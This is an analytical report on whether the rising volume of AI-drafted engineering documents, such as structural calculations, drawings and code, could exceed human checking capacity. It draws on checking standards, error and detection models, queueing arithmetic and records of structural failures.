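# Will AI-drafted engineering documents overwhelm human checking?

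## How engineering documents are produced, checked and signed

An engineering deliverable is a document that an engineer issues for other people to act on, such as a drawing, calculation, specification, report or code. Contractors build from the drawings and servers run the code, so a mistake in a deliverable can end up in the finished structure or system. Engineering firms therefore have people check deliverables before anyone uses them, and in many places the law holds a named engineer responsible for the result.

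AI models can now draft many of these documents in a fraction of the time a person needs. A deliverable counts as AI-drafted if a model first produced all or most of it, regardless of who corrects or signs it later. Checking it still takes a competent person hours. If drafts multiply without more hours to check them, documents will either queue or each get less attention, and more errors may get through. How likely that is depends on what the checks consist of, so this section follows one ordinary deliverable from start to finish.

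### One beam, from brief to building site

The calculations and drawings for a concrete floor beam in an office building start from a brief, which gives the designer the architect's layout and the use of the floor. In this example, the beam spans 7.2 metres and the neighbouring beams are 4 metres away on either side. The floor weighs 6 kilonewtons per square metre, and the designer allows another 3 for people and furniture. The designer multiplies the first figure by 1.35 and the second by 1.50, the safety factors that *EN 1990 Eurocode* (Formichi, 2025) gives for permanent and variable loads. The total is 12.6 kilonewtons per square metre, or 50.4 per metre of beam. For a beam that simply rests on its supports, the greatest bending moment is the load per metre times the span squared, divided by eight, which here is about 327 kilonewton-metres. A beam 400 millimetres deep and 550 wide needs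 roughly 2,600 square millimetres of steel to resist that, which six 25-millimetre bars provide. A drafter draws the six bars and lists them in a schedule for the steel supplier.

Little of this work is arithmetic. *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014) models the design of a similar office beam and splits the work into seven basic tasks: consult, obtain, derive, determine, calculate, insert and communicate. The designer can pick the wrong table, copy the right number into the wrong cell, or fail to tell the drafter about a late change.

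The designer reviews the work first, then passes it to a colleague. The colleague can repeat the calculation line by line, but this is slow and tends to carry over the designer's starting assumptions. A rough independent calculation is faster. *Quick Methods for Finding Errors in Structural Analysis and Design Results* (Hanson, 2006) lists ten such checks. One is a rule of thumb that a reinforced concrete beam should be about one-eighteenth as deep as its span. That gives 400 millimetres for this beam, so its depth looks right. Another is to add up the forces at the supports and compare the total with the weight the structure should carry. This beam carries about 363 kilonewtons in all, so if the computer output shows 90 at each end, some of the load is missing.

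Next, the colleague compares the drawing with the calculation, checking that it shows the six bars at the right diameter and in the right face of the beam. Finally, the colleague looks for omissions. These have no line to tick, so the colleague has to go back to the brief and ask, for instance, whether anyone allowed for the air duct that passes through the beam near its support.

Hanson drew the ten checks from interviews with 35 practising structural engineers, who gave 87 accounts of how they had found or would find an error. In 23, the engineer compared two approaches, such as a hand calculation and a computer result. In 22, the engineer recognised from earlier projects that something looked wrong. Engineers used rules of thumb in 7 and traced the path of the forces in 5. Another 14 problems surfaced on site, during or after construction. These figures show how much checking relies on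 engineers' sense of what the answer should be, but they can't give a detection rate (the share of the errors present that a check finds), because engineers can only describe errors that somebody noticed.

Once the drawings go out, the contractor builds from them and an inspector compares the work with them. This catches mistakes in construction. CROSS's *Confidential Reporting of Structural Safety newsletter 55* describes a cantilever beam that failed where a weld was missing, and its editors recommend site inspection for that reason. But if the drawing shows too little steel and the contractor follows it, the inspector will find nothing wrong.

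### Three levels of checking

How much checking the beam gets depends on what would happen if it fell. Annex B of BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British edition of the head standard in the Eurocodes (Europe's common rules for structural design), pairs three classes of consequence with three minimum levels of checking:

- For a greenhouse or a farm store, the person who prepared the design checks it. This is a self-check.
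- For homes and offices, other people in the organisation check it under the organisation's own procedure. This is a supervisory check, and it is the level for the office beam.
- For a grandstand or a concert hall, a different organisation checks it. This is an independent check.

The annex is guidance, and each country decides whether and how to use it. The forthcoming second generation of Eurocodes includes a rewritten annex on the same subject, but BSI says the first generation remains the applicable standard in the UK until 30 March 2028.

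The British rules for checking structures on main roads are in CG 300, published by Standards for Highways. Under the April 2021 version, another engineer from the designer's team may check a small single-span bridge, while a bridge with a span over 50 metres needs a check team from a separate organisation. Bridges between these categories need a separate team, which may belong to the same firm. The checker builds a new analytical model and may not swap calculation sheets with the designer, although the two may talk to ensure their results are comparable. The checker also confirms that the drawings accurately reflect the calculations. Construction cannot start until the approving authority has accepted the signed certificates.

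Under CG 300, that authority does not review detailed calculations, even if a designer submits them. This follows a policy the British ministry adopted after bridges failed during erection in Australia, Wales, Germany and Austria in the early 1970s. The ministry decided to examine design criteria and methods but not computations, and to require a certificate of independent checking. So the certificates would look the same if checkers became less thorough.

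Safety factors cover natural variation in loads, materials and dimensions, according to *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, a research review by Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023). They do not affect how often people err or how badly. A generous margin will sometimes save a bad design, but its size was not chosen to cover human errors. Formichi reports that a design following the Eurocode rules has on average a reliability index of about 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of roughly 7 in 100,000. But the standard, according to a note that Formichi reproduces, "does not make allowance for gross human errors".

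### Responsible charge and the seal

In the United States, a licensed engineer must also stamp the final version of a deliverable of this kind with a personal seal, and by doing so accepts responsible charge of the work. The Alabama Administrative Code defines responsible charge as "direct control, personal supervision of, and legal responsibility for" the work, and the engineer is expected to have made the technical decisions in the documents. In North Carolina, the engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work as well as control over it, according to 2026 training slides from the state's transport department (NCDOT).

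A signature at the end is therefore not enough. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds in a position statement that an engineer who takes no part in the design and only reviews the finished drawings does not have responsible charge. Its ethics board applied this principle to a firm that had prepared the drawings for a public agency's pipe repairs. The agency's staff had made every engineering decision and had never given the firm the data on the pipes' condition. The board found that it would be unethical for the firm's engineer to seal the drawings, even after reviewing them.

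In case 86-02, the board ruled that a chief engineer had acted unethically by sealing plans he had not reviewed in detail. His firm had too many projects for him to review each design that closely, and he trusted his staff. Many engineers objected that the ruling would condemn normal practice. In case 90-06 the board softened it, allowing an engineer to seal plans that others prepared under his or her direction, as long as the engineer has checked them "in some detail". Nobody has defined how much detail that is. The profession's standard had therefore moved some way towards normal practice long before AI drafting, because engineers had more work than they could review in detail.

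### Kinds of error

Hanson sorts the causes of wrong predictions into four groups, which are simplification of the real structure, approximations in the formulas, rounding, and human error. Design standards allow for most of the first three. Checkers have to catch human error, and dividing it further is useful because a check that works well on one kind can be useless against another.

A slip is a mistake in carrying out the right method, such as a misplaced decimal point. A checker can find it by repeating the calculation or, if the slip is large, by comparing the result with a rule of thumb.

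A calculation can have correct arithmetic and still be wrong because it starts from a wrong assumption. Suppose the designer of the office beam treats its ends as rigidly fixed when they are free to rotate. The calculated moment at mid-span drops to a third of its true value, and every later line follows correctly from that. Livesey (2025), in *What we're learning from CROSS*, describes a case from CROSS, the British scheme for confidential reports of safety problems. To save time, someone modelled the masonry walls on a concrete slab as slim concrete walls, and the software treated them as stiff beams that helped to carry the load. The slab therefore had less than half the reinforcement it needed, and it cracked. Nobody had done a basic hand calculation or an independent review.

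A second check does not always catch errors. In a report carried by Building Engineer's *CROSS UK*, a steel plate in a staircase connection bent in a completely different way from what the calculation assumed. The main design team's structural engineer checked the proposals but missed this, as did the certifying engineer. But the peer review described in Building Engineer's *Concern over construction sequence of concrete frame* found that several parts of a critical slab were considerably short of steel, which risked a collapse. These two cases don't show how well such reviews work in general.

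Omissions are things left out, like the forgotten duct. Mismatches are disagreements between documents that may each look sound alone, so a checker can find them only by comparing the documents. If the calculation calls for six 25-millimetre bars and the drawing shows six 20-millimetre bars, the beam gets 36% less steel and loses most of the margin provided by the load factors.

### Code review, the software counterpart

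Software teams rely on code review. A programmer who wants to change a program opens a pull request, which shows the proposed change line by line with a note on its purpose. Someone other than the author must read it, ask for any corrections, and approve it before the change merges into the shared program. This is usually a supervisory check, since the author and reviewer tend to work for the same organisation, and most software needs no engineer's seal.

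The kinds of error are fairly similar. The big difference is that programmers can run code before they release it. Many teams run automatic tests on every pull request, and if a fault gets through, they can often withdraw the change within minutes. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, but they give the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on reading the code.

Engineers cannot test a whole building by running it, as programmers can with software. They test materials and components and simulate the whole frame on a computer, but a simulation depends on the modeller's assumptions, as the case of the cracked slab showed. Years of safe use are also limited evidence that a design is sound. Lawrence (2023), who works at the engineering firm Arup, points out in *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority* that a design mistake can stay hidden until an exceptional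 wind, snowfall, fire or earthquake. An engineer can repeat it for years and still build up an impressive record of completed buildings. Human checking has to catch errors in a beam's design that testing would help to catch in software, so findings about code review apply to structures only with caution.

### What AI drafting changes

AI reduces the work needed to produce a draft. A designer who once worked up one floor layout can ask for ten, each with its own calculations. However, the person who submits the work may not know how the model reached the result.

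Designers do part of their checking while they design. Lawrence describes good practice as starting with simple models and adding complexity slowly, so that the team tests its understanding at every stage. In 2023 he was already worried that conventional software lets engineers jump straight to detailed models that are sometimes almost impossible to understand or check. An AI-drafted calculation can remove the intermediate stages, so the self-check becomes a matter of reading unfamiliar work that the AI cannot reliably explain. Someone reading an AI's draft does at least start fresh, whereas Ren and colleagues note that designers overlook errors in their own work partly because they are so familiar with it.

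Independence also becomes harder to define. Two firms that never share calculation sheets may still get the same wrong assumption if they ask the same AI model for a calculation. Responsible charge is also hard to reconcile with a draft that arrives finished from an outside source. NCEES (2025), the council of US licensing boards, has adopted a position statement on responsible use of AI.

None of this means that more errors must get through. A model may make fewer slips than a tired designer. To find out, one has to measure several things separately. The first is the number of deliverables. The second is the error rate, the errors per deliverable before any check. With the detection rate of all the checks together, and assuming that people correct what they find, these give the number of escaped errors, meaning those still in the documents after every check:

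escaped errors = deliverables × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose an office issues 100 deliverables a month with two errors in each, and its checks find 80% of them. Forty errors go undetected, or 0.4 per deliverable. If AI drafting triples the output and nothing else changes, 120 errors go undetected, which is still 0.4 per deliverable. But checking capacity, the hours of competent checking available in the month, may not triple. If it stays at 300 hours, each deliverable gets one hour of checking instead of three. If the detection rate then falls to 50%, 300 errors go undetected, or one per deliverable. If the AI drafts contained only half as many errors, 150 would go undetected, or 0.5 per deliverable, which is still slightly worse than before. These numbers are invented, and experiments would be needed to find how far detection falls when time runs short.

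The last quantity is the harm done by an escaped error. A misspelt room name does no harm, surplus steel wastes money, and the 20-millimetre bars could kill people. Many drafts also describe things that nobody will build, so escaped errors could rise without a matching rise in harm. Checks also catch some errors more easily than others. With a rough calculation, a checker will catch a beam at half its proper depth but miss one that is 5% too shallow. That is a sensible use of limited time, though the checker would also miss the forgotten duct.

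## Models of errors, volume and checking time

Around 1980, structural engineers began writing formulas for how effectively a check finds errors, to work out how much checking was worth paying for. These formulas still give a first estimate of how much detection falls when AI drafting leaves fewer checking hours for each document.

### What an hour of checking finds

Kupfer and Rackwitz (1980), in *Models for Human Error and Control in Structural Reliability*, modelled both how errors arise and how checkers find them. Ren and colleagues describe the second part as an exponential curve in checking time. The idea behind such a curve is that an error nobody has found yet is equally likely to turn up in any minute of the check, however long the checker has been at it. The share of errors still undetected after t hours is then

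exp(−t / τ)

where τ, the time constant, is larger for slower checkers. A check that lasts exactly τ finds about 63% of the errors. If τ is 2.89 hours, every two hours of checking halve what is left, so two hours find 50%, four find 75% and eight find 94%.

Checkers find far more errors in the first hours of a check than in the last. Cutting an eight-hour check by two hours lowers the share of errors found by 6 percentage points, but cutting a four-hour check by two hours lowers it by 25. If checkers find 80% of the errors in a document in three hours, they find only 42% in one hour.

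Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, proposed separate models for self-checks, detailed independent checks and quick overview checks. They let detection depend on the size of the error and the checker's experience as well as on time. They found that fairly simple models could describe parts of these processes, although they had limited data. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, still use the exponential curve, in which detection depends only on time, to model people reviewing AI drafts, but they also assume that some errors will remain however much review is done.

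### How many checks are worth having

Another way to model checking is to count checks instead of hours. Nessim and Jordaan (1985), in *Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability*, treated checking as a series of trials, each of which either finds an error or misses it. If each check finds 75% of the remaining errors, two checks find 94% of the original errors and three find 98%.

That arithmetic only works if the checks are independent, an assumption Nessim and Jordaan thought too strong. They replaced it with a weaker condition called exchangeability, under which the order of the checks doesn't affect the probabilities, but the result of one check can carry information about the next. If the first checker misses an error, that is some evidence that the error is hard to see, so the second checker is more likely to miss it too. Suppose a check finds 95% of the easy errors and 55% of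 the hard ones, with equal numbers of each. One check still finds 75% overall, but two checks leave 10% of the errors in place rather than the 6% that independence would give. At the extreme, both checkers share the same wrong assumption and the second check adds nothing.

Even independent checks soon cost more than they save. Of 100 errors, the first check finds 75, the second 19 and the third 5, for roughly the same fee each time. Ren and colleagues report that Nowak added the cost of checking to a model by Rackwitz and found that the best number of checks was one or two. In *Effect of Human Error on Structural Safety* (1979), Nowak also compared checking with other ways of controlling gross errors, such as load-testing the finished structure or raising the safety factors. The errors varied so much in kind and size that Nowak recommended dealing with them one at a time.

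Stewart and Melchers reached a similar number in *Error control in member design* (1989) by simulating the design of a steel rafter. They found that checks with an efficiency of 0.6 to 0.9 raised reliability the most, and that two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures from human error. Two checks at 0.6 would still leave 16% of the errors in the design, so at that efficiency the result presumably depends on many errors being too small to make a rafter fail.

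*Optimization of structural design checking* then added financial factors, including whether the designer is insured. For the same kind of rafter, the best policy was a thorough self-check followed by an overview check. A detailed independent check was worth its cost only if a failure would be catastrophic. This is close to the Eurocode's tiered system, which requires an outside checker for a concert hall but not for a farm storage building.

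In *The choice of optimal checking strategies for error control in structural engineering*, Nessim and Jordaan (1989) likewise set the checking effort by weighing the errors that would remain. In these models, a firm can buy another check whenever it is worth the price. The worry about AI drafting is that, for some time, there may be no competent checkers available to hire.

### De Haan's simulated beam

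In a master's thesis, *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering*, de Haan (2012) simulated a whole beam design on a computer, including errors. The thesis led to the paper that splits the design into seven basic tasks.

De Haan and colleagues gave each task a probability of error that depends on how much thought it takes. A routine calculation goes wrong about once in 39,000 attempts, and one that needs fresh reasoning about once in 50. The computer works through the tasks in order and draws a random number for each. If the number is below the error probability, the computer multiplies the task's result by a random error factor, which may represent a small miscalculation or a slipped decimal point, and passes the wrong value to the next task. The final output is a beam design with a specific depth and amount of steel. In a second step, the computer applies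 random loads to the beam and counts how often it fails.

The model treats checks as loops. The designer or the supervisor compares the result with what seems realistic, and if it falls outside those limits, the design is repeated. After two rounds, the computer continues with the wrong value.

Without any check, 22% of the designs contained errors. The designer's self-check reduced this to 15%, and a supervisory check on top reduced it to 11%. The supervisor removed only about a quarter of the faulty designs that the self-check had left, but these were the ones that mattered. Designs with far too little steel over the supports almost disappeared.

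Supervision therefore reduced the probability of failure much more than it reduced the number of faulty designs. The two accounts of the work differ on the size of the effect. The thesis reports that supervision cut the failure probability by a factor of 2.4 to 4.0 compared with a self-check alone. The results in the later paper imply a factor of about 3 to 5. For an experienced designer, failures fell from 1.1 to 0.3 per thousand for a beam in a frame, and from 5.2 to 1.0 per thousand for a single beam.

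None of these figures is the chance that a real beam will collapse. Even the supervised single beam fails about 14 times as often as a design that follows the Eurocode should. De Haan and colleagues call their error probabilities quite subjective and accept the results only for comparing one process with another. The thesis calls the failure probability with no checking unrealistic, because designers always check their own work, mostly without noticing. The 78% is therefore the least trustworthy of the three figures.

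The comparison between checks is still useful for AI-drafted work. A supervisor who looks for implausible results will catch an AI draft that is wildly wrong and pass one that is wrong by a believable amount. But the simulation cannot show how volume affects checking, because the simulated supervisor checks every beam the same way, whether there are ten that week or a hundred.

### A worked example with 40 checking hours

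To bring volume in, one can combine the exponential curve with a count of the errors that designers make. Suppose an office issues N packages of calculations and drawings a week. Each package takes m small design tasks, and a fraction e of the tasks goes wrong. The checkers have H hours a week and divide them equally between the packages. Then

escaped errors per week = N × m × e × exp(−H / (N × τ))

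*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on human review of AI output, also multiplies volume, error probability and the share of errors missed, but does not specify how that share depends on checking time.

Suppose each package takes 200 tasks, the checkers have 40 hours, and the time constant is still 2.89 hours. These three numbers are invented. The error rate is 0.0163 per task, the average from Stewart's survey of short design tasks. At that rate, each package contains an average of 3.26 errors before checking.

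| Packages a week | Hours per package | Share of errors found | Errors found a week | Errors escaped a week | Escaped errors per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 75% | 24 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2 | 50% | 33 | 33 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 24% | 39 | 124 | 2.5 |

Doubling the volume quadruples the number of escaped errors, because checkers miss twice as many errors in each of twice as many packages. At five times the volume, about fifteen times as many errors escape.

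Meanwhile, the number of errors the checkers catch each week rises from 24 to 33 to 39. A manager who tracked this number might conclude that checking had never worked better. Naito similarly argues that institutions in general can respond only to the errors they observe.

AI drafts could make up for the thinner checks by containing fewer errors. At 20 packages a week, the error rate would have to fall to a quarter of its old value to keep missed errors at 8 a week, or to half to keep them at 0.8 per package. At 50 packages a week, it would have to fall to about a fifteenth, or roughly one error in 900 tasks, to keep the same weekly total, or to a third to keep the same number per package.

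Which of these targets matters depends on whose risk is in question. A resident cares about the errors in their own building's package, while a regulator or an insurer, who has to deal with every failure, cares about the total. Either way, the office needs to know what its error rate was before it brought in AI. But Han, Love and Peña-Mora (2013) report in *A system dynamics model for assessing the impacts of design errors* that most design and construction firms do not measure how many errors they create.

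The office could also check half of its 20 packages properly and leave the rest unchecked. The formula predicts that 41 errors would then escape, compared with 33 if the hours were spread evenly, because the first two hours spent on a package find more errors than the third and fourth. Selective checking works better only if someone can tell in advance which packages are risky.

### Letting documents wait

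So far the checkers have kept up with the volume by spending less time on each package. They could instead insist on four hours for each and let the packages queue. No more than 10 packages would then leave the office each week, with about 8 escaped errors in total, as before, but packages would be delayed.

A simple formula from queueing theory gives the size of the delay. If packages arrive at random and the time each takes to check varies widely around its average, then

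mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both rates are in packages per week and the time includes the check itself. With capacity for 10 packages a week and 8 arriving, a package spends half a week in the system on average. With 9.5 arriving, it spends two weeks. At 10 or more there is no stable average, and the queue keeps growing. If 20 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 10 a week. After ten weeks, 100 packages are waiting and the newest will not reach a checker for another ten.

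Queues form even below capacity because documents arrive in bunches, some checks run long, and checkers can't use idle time on one day to clear work that arrives later. If every check took exactly four hours, the averages would fall to 0.3 weeks and about one week.

Bartolucci and Vivo argue that AI can make this irregularity worse. In one of their illustrations, a task takes a person about an hour by hand. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of the drafts contain an error that the review misses and that needs a long repair later. The AI route is still faster on average, at 0.85 hours per task. Yet when one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of about 42 minutes before work starts, compared with 33 minutes if people do everything by hand. The AI route has shorter waits only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, at which point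 the manual team is close to overload.

An office near its limit can reduce delays by shortening checks, but more errors will escape. Suppose 12 packages arrive each week. With four-hour checks, the queue never stabilizes. If the checkers cut the average to three hours, a package gets through in about four working days, and roughly 14 errors escape each week. If they cut it to two hours, a package gets through in less than one working day, and about 20 errors escape. These error figures assume that every check takes the average time. The client notices the shorter wait at once, but nobody notices the six extra errors that week.

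Reviewers are therefore tempted to check less, and even diligent ones may do so. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who weighs the harm from delay against the harm from a missed error rationally skips more drafts as the queue grows. In another of their illustrations, risky drafts become more common and the queue lengthens, and the reviewer goes from reading every draft with more than about an 11% chance of error to reading only those above 33%. These percentages are only illustrative, but the model implies that reviewers check less when there are more errors to find.

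Naito cites evidence from patent offices that something like this happens. When promotion left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Naito proposes capping total review time, while still giving each document a full review and carrying unfinished work over to the next period. This protects the depth of each review but doesn't control the queue unless someone also limits what enters it.

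Contractors on British main roads must wait for certificates, which has a similar effect because a late check visibly delays the job. But a team can still shorten the check to meet the deadline.

### How far the assumptions hold

The worked example depends most on checking hours staying fixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book about running AI systems that write software, likewise assumes that review capacity does not grow when the agents produce more patches. Naito allows capacity to grow, but more slowly than the work. If the work grows by 30% a year, a one-off doubling of capacity absorbs only 2.6 years of growth.

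A design office, though, may be able to find the extra hours. At 20 packages a week, the office in the example needs 80 checking hours to keep the number of escaped errors per package where it was, and 120 to keep the weekly total where it was. That means one or two more full-time checkers, and designers freed from drafting by AI could fill those posts if they are competent to check. At 50 packages a week, the office needs 200 or about 430 hours, which means between four and ten more checkers and would make it a different kind of firm. Bartolucci and Vivo also warn against measuring checking capacity by headcount, because the limit is often the time of a few senior reviewers.

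Making checkers faster helps as much as adding hours, because the hours and the time constant enter the formula only as a ratio. A tool that halved the time constant would have the same effect as adding 40 checking hours a week. If checkers took twice as long to navigate an unfamiliar AI draft, the office would lose half its effective capacity even with no rise in volume.

Repairing escaped errors can also reduce the hours available for checking. Suppose a quarter of these errors come back in the same week, and each takes two of the checkers' 40 hours. Doubling the volume then raises the number of escaped errors from about 10 a week to about 50, because repairs leave less time for checking, so more errors escape and need repair. This loop may be quick in software, where faults can surface within days. A structural error may take decades to surface, a delay that leaves more time for checking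 but is otherwise worse.

The volume also doesn't have to grow without limit. Naito's argument applies only to fields where anyone may submit work for review, such as patents. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. A design office chooses how many commissions to accept and can stop accepting more when its checkers have no spare time. A public authority that has to approve other people's designs is more like the patent office.

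The formula also gives every task the same chance of going wrong and every error the same chance of being found, although both vary. Ren and colleagues report that Melchers objected to a constant error rate because error depends on the task's complexity, and in de Haan's figures the hardest calculations go wrong almost 800 times as often as the most routine. An average is good enough for counting designers' errors but less adequate for predicting what checkers will find. Suppose half of the errors are easy to find, with a time constant of one hour, and the other half are hard, with a time constant of 5.5 hours. A four-hour check still finds 75% overall, but at 20 packages a week, 27 errors escape instead of 33, because even a short check catches most of the easy ones. Volume therefore has a slightly milder effect than in the table, and most of the errors that escape are hard to find.

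The harm then depends on whether the errors that are hard to catch are also the dangerous ones. In de Haan's simulation, the supervisor caught the largest errors most readily, which would keep harm from rising as fast as the error count. The case of the cracked slab suggests that serious errors can also be hard to catch, because its software model treated the walls as stiff beams and the result looked like ordinary output.

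Errors that no check can find, like those in Bartolucci and Vivo's floor, limit how much extra checking time can help. If checkers can never see a tenth of the errors, about 11 escape each week at 10 packages. At 50 packages, more than 16 would escape even if the checkers had unlimited time. Only better drafts or a different kind of check could bring that number back down.

The exponential curve can also be wrong if the checks are not independent. It predicts that two people who spend two hours each will find exactly as many errors as one person who spends four. In practice, a second person may immediately notice errors the first would never see, or may miss the same ones. If an office replaces its second checker with the AI model that wrote the draft, the model will probably miss the same errors as the first checker, and the formula would overstate how many errors the checks find.

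*On the Dependency Between Optimal Redundancy and Optimal Inspection of Structural Systems* (Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues, 2025) models structures that can lose a member to a design error or some other shock. In the model, more frequent damage of this kind justified more inspections over the structure's life. Letting errors through the design check therefore moves some of the checking work to the finished structure, where a repair costs more than correcting a drawing.

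Some documents never reach a site. If AI drafting doubles output because designers now produce two versions of every floor, only 10 of the 20 weekly packages go to site. An office that checks all 20 for two hours each sends about 16 errors to site. If it waits for the client to choose and checks only the chosen 10 for four hours each, it sends 8, the same as before it had AI.

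## Records of structural failures, defects and rework

The checking formulas require an error rate and a detection rate, and records of structural failures and defects are one possible source for both. Researchers have several large collections of these records, which are good evidence of what kinds of mistake lead to damage but much poorer evidence of how many mistakes checkers catch.

### Eight hundred cases from insurers

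*Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (Matousek and Schneider, 1976) studied about 800 structural failures. Insurance companies supplied the cases, so each failure presumably did enough damage to prompt a claim. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, 2014) calls the study the starting point for many later ones and reports its conclusion that effective control could have prevented many of the failures. *What Goes up, Shouldn’t Come down* (Love, Lopez and colleagues, 2011) cites it for the finding that gross human errors can cause 80 to 90% of failures in buildings, bridges and other civil engineering structures.

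Later work gives similar figures. Ren and colleagues report that many studies attribute 60 to 90% of structural failures to human error. Terwel's 2014 doctoral thesis on the Dutch building industry, *Structural Safety*, puts the share at about 90%.

The percentage of failures caused by human error hardly changes when checking gets better or worse. Suppose 90 of every 100 failures come from human error and 10 from other causes. If better checking prevented half of the 90, human error would still cause 45 of the remaining 55 failures, or 82%. If AI drafting doubled the 90 instead, the share would be 180 out of 190, or 95%. Someone who tracked only the percentage could easily miss that failures from human error had doubled.

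The label "human error" also gives little information about how the design was checked. Ren and colleagues complain that most investigations in construction stop once they have found a "design error" or a "construction error", without tracing what led to it. One deeper cause they mention is a budget with too little money for checking the design. In a table of causes, a project with that problem looks the same as one where a careful checker missed something.

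According to Love and colleagues, Schneider reported in 1997 that rigorous design checks can detect 32% of errors, and that an independent third party could account for as much as 55% of design errors. It is unclear from their wording whether the 55% includes the 32% or adds to it, for a total of up to 87%.

Neither number is safe to use as a detection rate. If they come from failures, as the 1976 data did, they are judgements about errors that whoever checked the work had already missed. Suppose designers make 1,000 errors and the checks catch 900. Investigators look at the 100 that escaped and judge that an outside checker would have found 55. If the checks had caught only 500, investigators might have judged that an outside checker would have found 275 of the other 500. They would report 55% in both cases, even though the checks caught 90% of the errors in the first and 50% in the second.

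Hindsight probably inflates such judgements, because an error looks easy to find once a crack has revealed it. But errors that have survived a check are likely to be harder to find than average, so the same outside checker might find a larger share of the errors in drawings that have not been checked before.

Some errors that escape checking are not hard to find. The Hotel New World in Singapore collapsed in 1986, killing 33 people. Love and colleagues report that its structural engineer had allowed for the occupants, furniture and fittings but had left out the weight of the building. Hanson's check of the support forces against the total load would expose such an omission only if the checker calculated the total independently, because the support forces would agree with the engineer's own total.

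### Three Dutch collections

In April 2003, five balconies fell from a new apartment building in Maastricht and killed two people. Terwel and colleagues describe how a steel column that helped hold up the balconies stood on a small concrete ridge at the edge of the lowest slab. The project team had moved the column outwards for appearance and made the lowest slab thinner to save money. The slab cracked during construction, and the builders added a steel support that seemed to solve the problem. The ridge later broke, bringing down the balconies above. A criminal court fined the engineer responsible for the design €22,500 because nobody had adequately checked the ridge's details or investigated further after the cracks appeared.

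The collapse prompted several Dutch efforts to record failures systematically. Terwel and colleagues compared three of the resulting databases, which together hold 741 cases. One draws on articles in *Cobouw*, a building industry newspaper, and another on the awards of a Dutch arbitration institute for construction disputes. The third, ABC registration, is a confidential reporting scheme similar to CROSS.

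| Source of the cases | Cases | Main cause in design | Main cause in construction | When people discovered the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 401 | 15% | 30% | 21% in construction, 67% in use |
| Arbitration awards | 151 | 26% | 30% | 25% in construction, 67% in use |
| Voluntary reports (ABC) | 189 | 61% | 31% | 27% in design, 50% in construction |

The share of cases that began in design is four times as high in the voluntary ABC reports as in the newspaper. This is because the sources record different kinds of problems. Newspapers seldom cover a mistake that somebody corrects on paper, and nobody goes to arbitration over one, whereas 84% of the ABC reports concern problems that had done no damage. Terwel and colleagues average the newspaper, arbitration and ABC figures and conclude that about 35% of failures originate in design and 30% in construction. Without the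 ABC reports, the design figure would be about 20%.

What the records contain also depends on who reports. Local building control officers submitted nearly 70% of the ABC cases, and 38% of the cases involved reinforcement, a far larger share than in the other two databases. Terwel and colleagues think this is probably because these officers look at reinforcement more often. An error that no official routinely looks for, such as a wrong assumption deep in a computer model, is less likely to enter the register.

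Only about 15% of the newspaper cases involved an unusual design, so most of the failures were in ordinary buildings. In 19% of the arbitration cases, a change during design or construction contributed to the problem. It is easy to update the calculation after a late change and forget the drawing, and AI drafting makes changes easier to produce. But Terwel and colleagues warn against treating such factors as causes, because researchers usually don't know how common those factors are in projects that went well. If a fifth of all projects have late changes, we would expect to see about 19% by chance.

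Terwel's thesis reports a national survey in which people in the industry rated one project that had been successful in terms of structural safety and one that had been less so. Six factors stood out: control (which includes checking), communication, risk management, the allocation of responsibilities, safety culture and knowledge sharing. Comparing the two kinds of project is better than studying failures alone, but respondents already knew which project had gone badly, and that may have lowered their opinion of its checking.

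### Few deaths, many mistakes

Dutch researchers have estimated that the country's building industry makes 20,000 mistakes a year, though not all lead to failure. If that rate held for the roughly two decades the three databases cover, the databases contain about one mistake in 500.

Deaths are rarer still. The newspaper database lists 43 in 17 years, 38 of them during construction or rebuilding. Terwel and colleagues estimate that the risk of dying in a structural failure at home is about one in 90 million per year. They add that a single disaster with many victims would change this figure considerably, and none occurred in those years.

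They give two reasons why so few people die from so many mistakes. Real structures tend to be stronger than calculated, because loads are also carried along other paths and materials are stronger than specified. Structures also often crack or sag before they fall. At the Bos en Lommerplein in Amsterdam, large cracks appeared in a concrete deck, and people left the surrounding shops, homes and offices. Investigators then found serious flaws in the deck and the building next to it, but the only losses were financial.

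This margin is reassuring for residents, but it makes deaths a poor early warning. If AI drafting doubled the number of escaped errors, spare strength and visible cracks would keep many of the extra errors from killing anyone, and the death rate might not change noticeably for years. The number of reported failures is not a much better warning. It rose in the newspaper database between 1991 and 2007, but Terwel and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from more failures rather than greater media attention and a growing readiness to sue. A rise after AI drafting arrives would be equally hard to interpret, especially because AI itself will attract attention.

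### The Irish cases

*A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland* (Duckenfield, 2016) attributes about 60% of failures to contractors and 40% to designers. Duckenfield, a structural engineer with over 40 years' experience, collected failures and near misses, some from work as an expert witness, and interviewed other senior engineers about theirs. The thesis presents 32 of these cases.

The 60–40 split, which Duckenfield calls significant, is weak evidence of a real difference because it rests on only 32 cases. It amounts to about 19 cases against 13, and 32 tosses of a fair coin would be at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The cases are also not a random sample, since Duckenfield chose them from a longer list for their technical detail and interesting lessons.

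The result on severity is more relevant to AI drafting, because any errors it adds would be on the designer's side. The three failures with the worst potential consequences, each of which could have killed several people, were all designer errors. They involved a large curved bridge, a precast staircase in a school, and a building on concrete piles in chemically contaminated ground. Three cases are very few, but there is a plausible reason for the pattern. A wrong design assumption can weaken every part of a structure that depends on it, while a bad weld weakens one connection.

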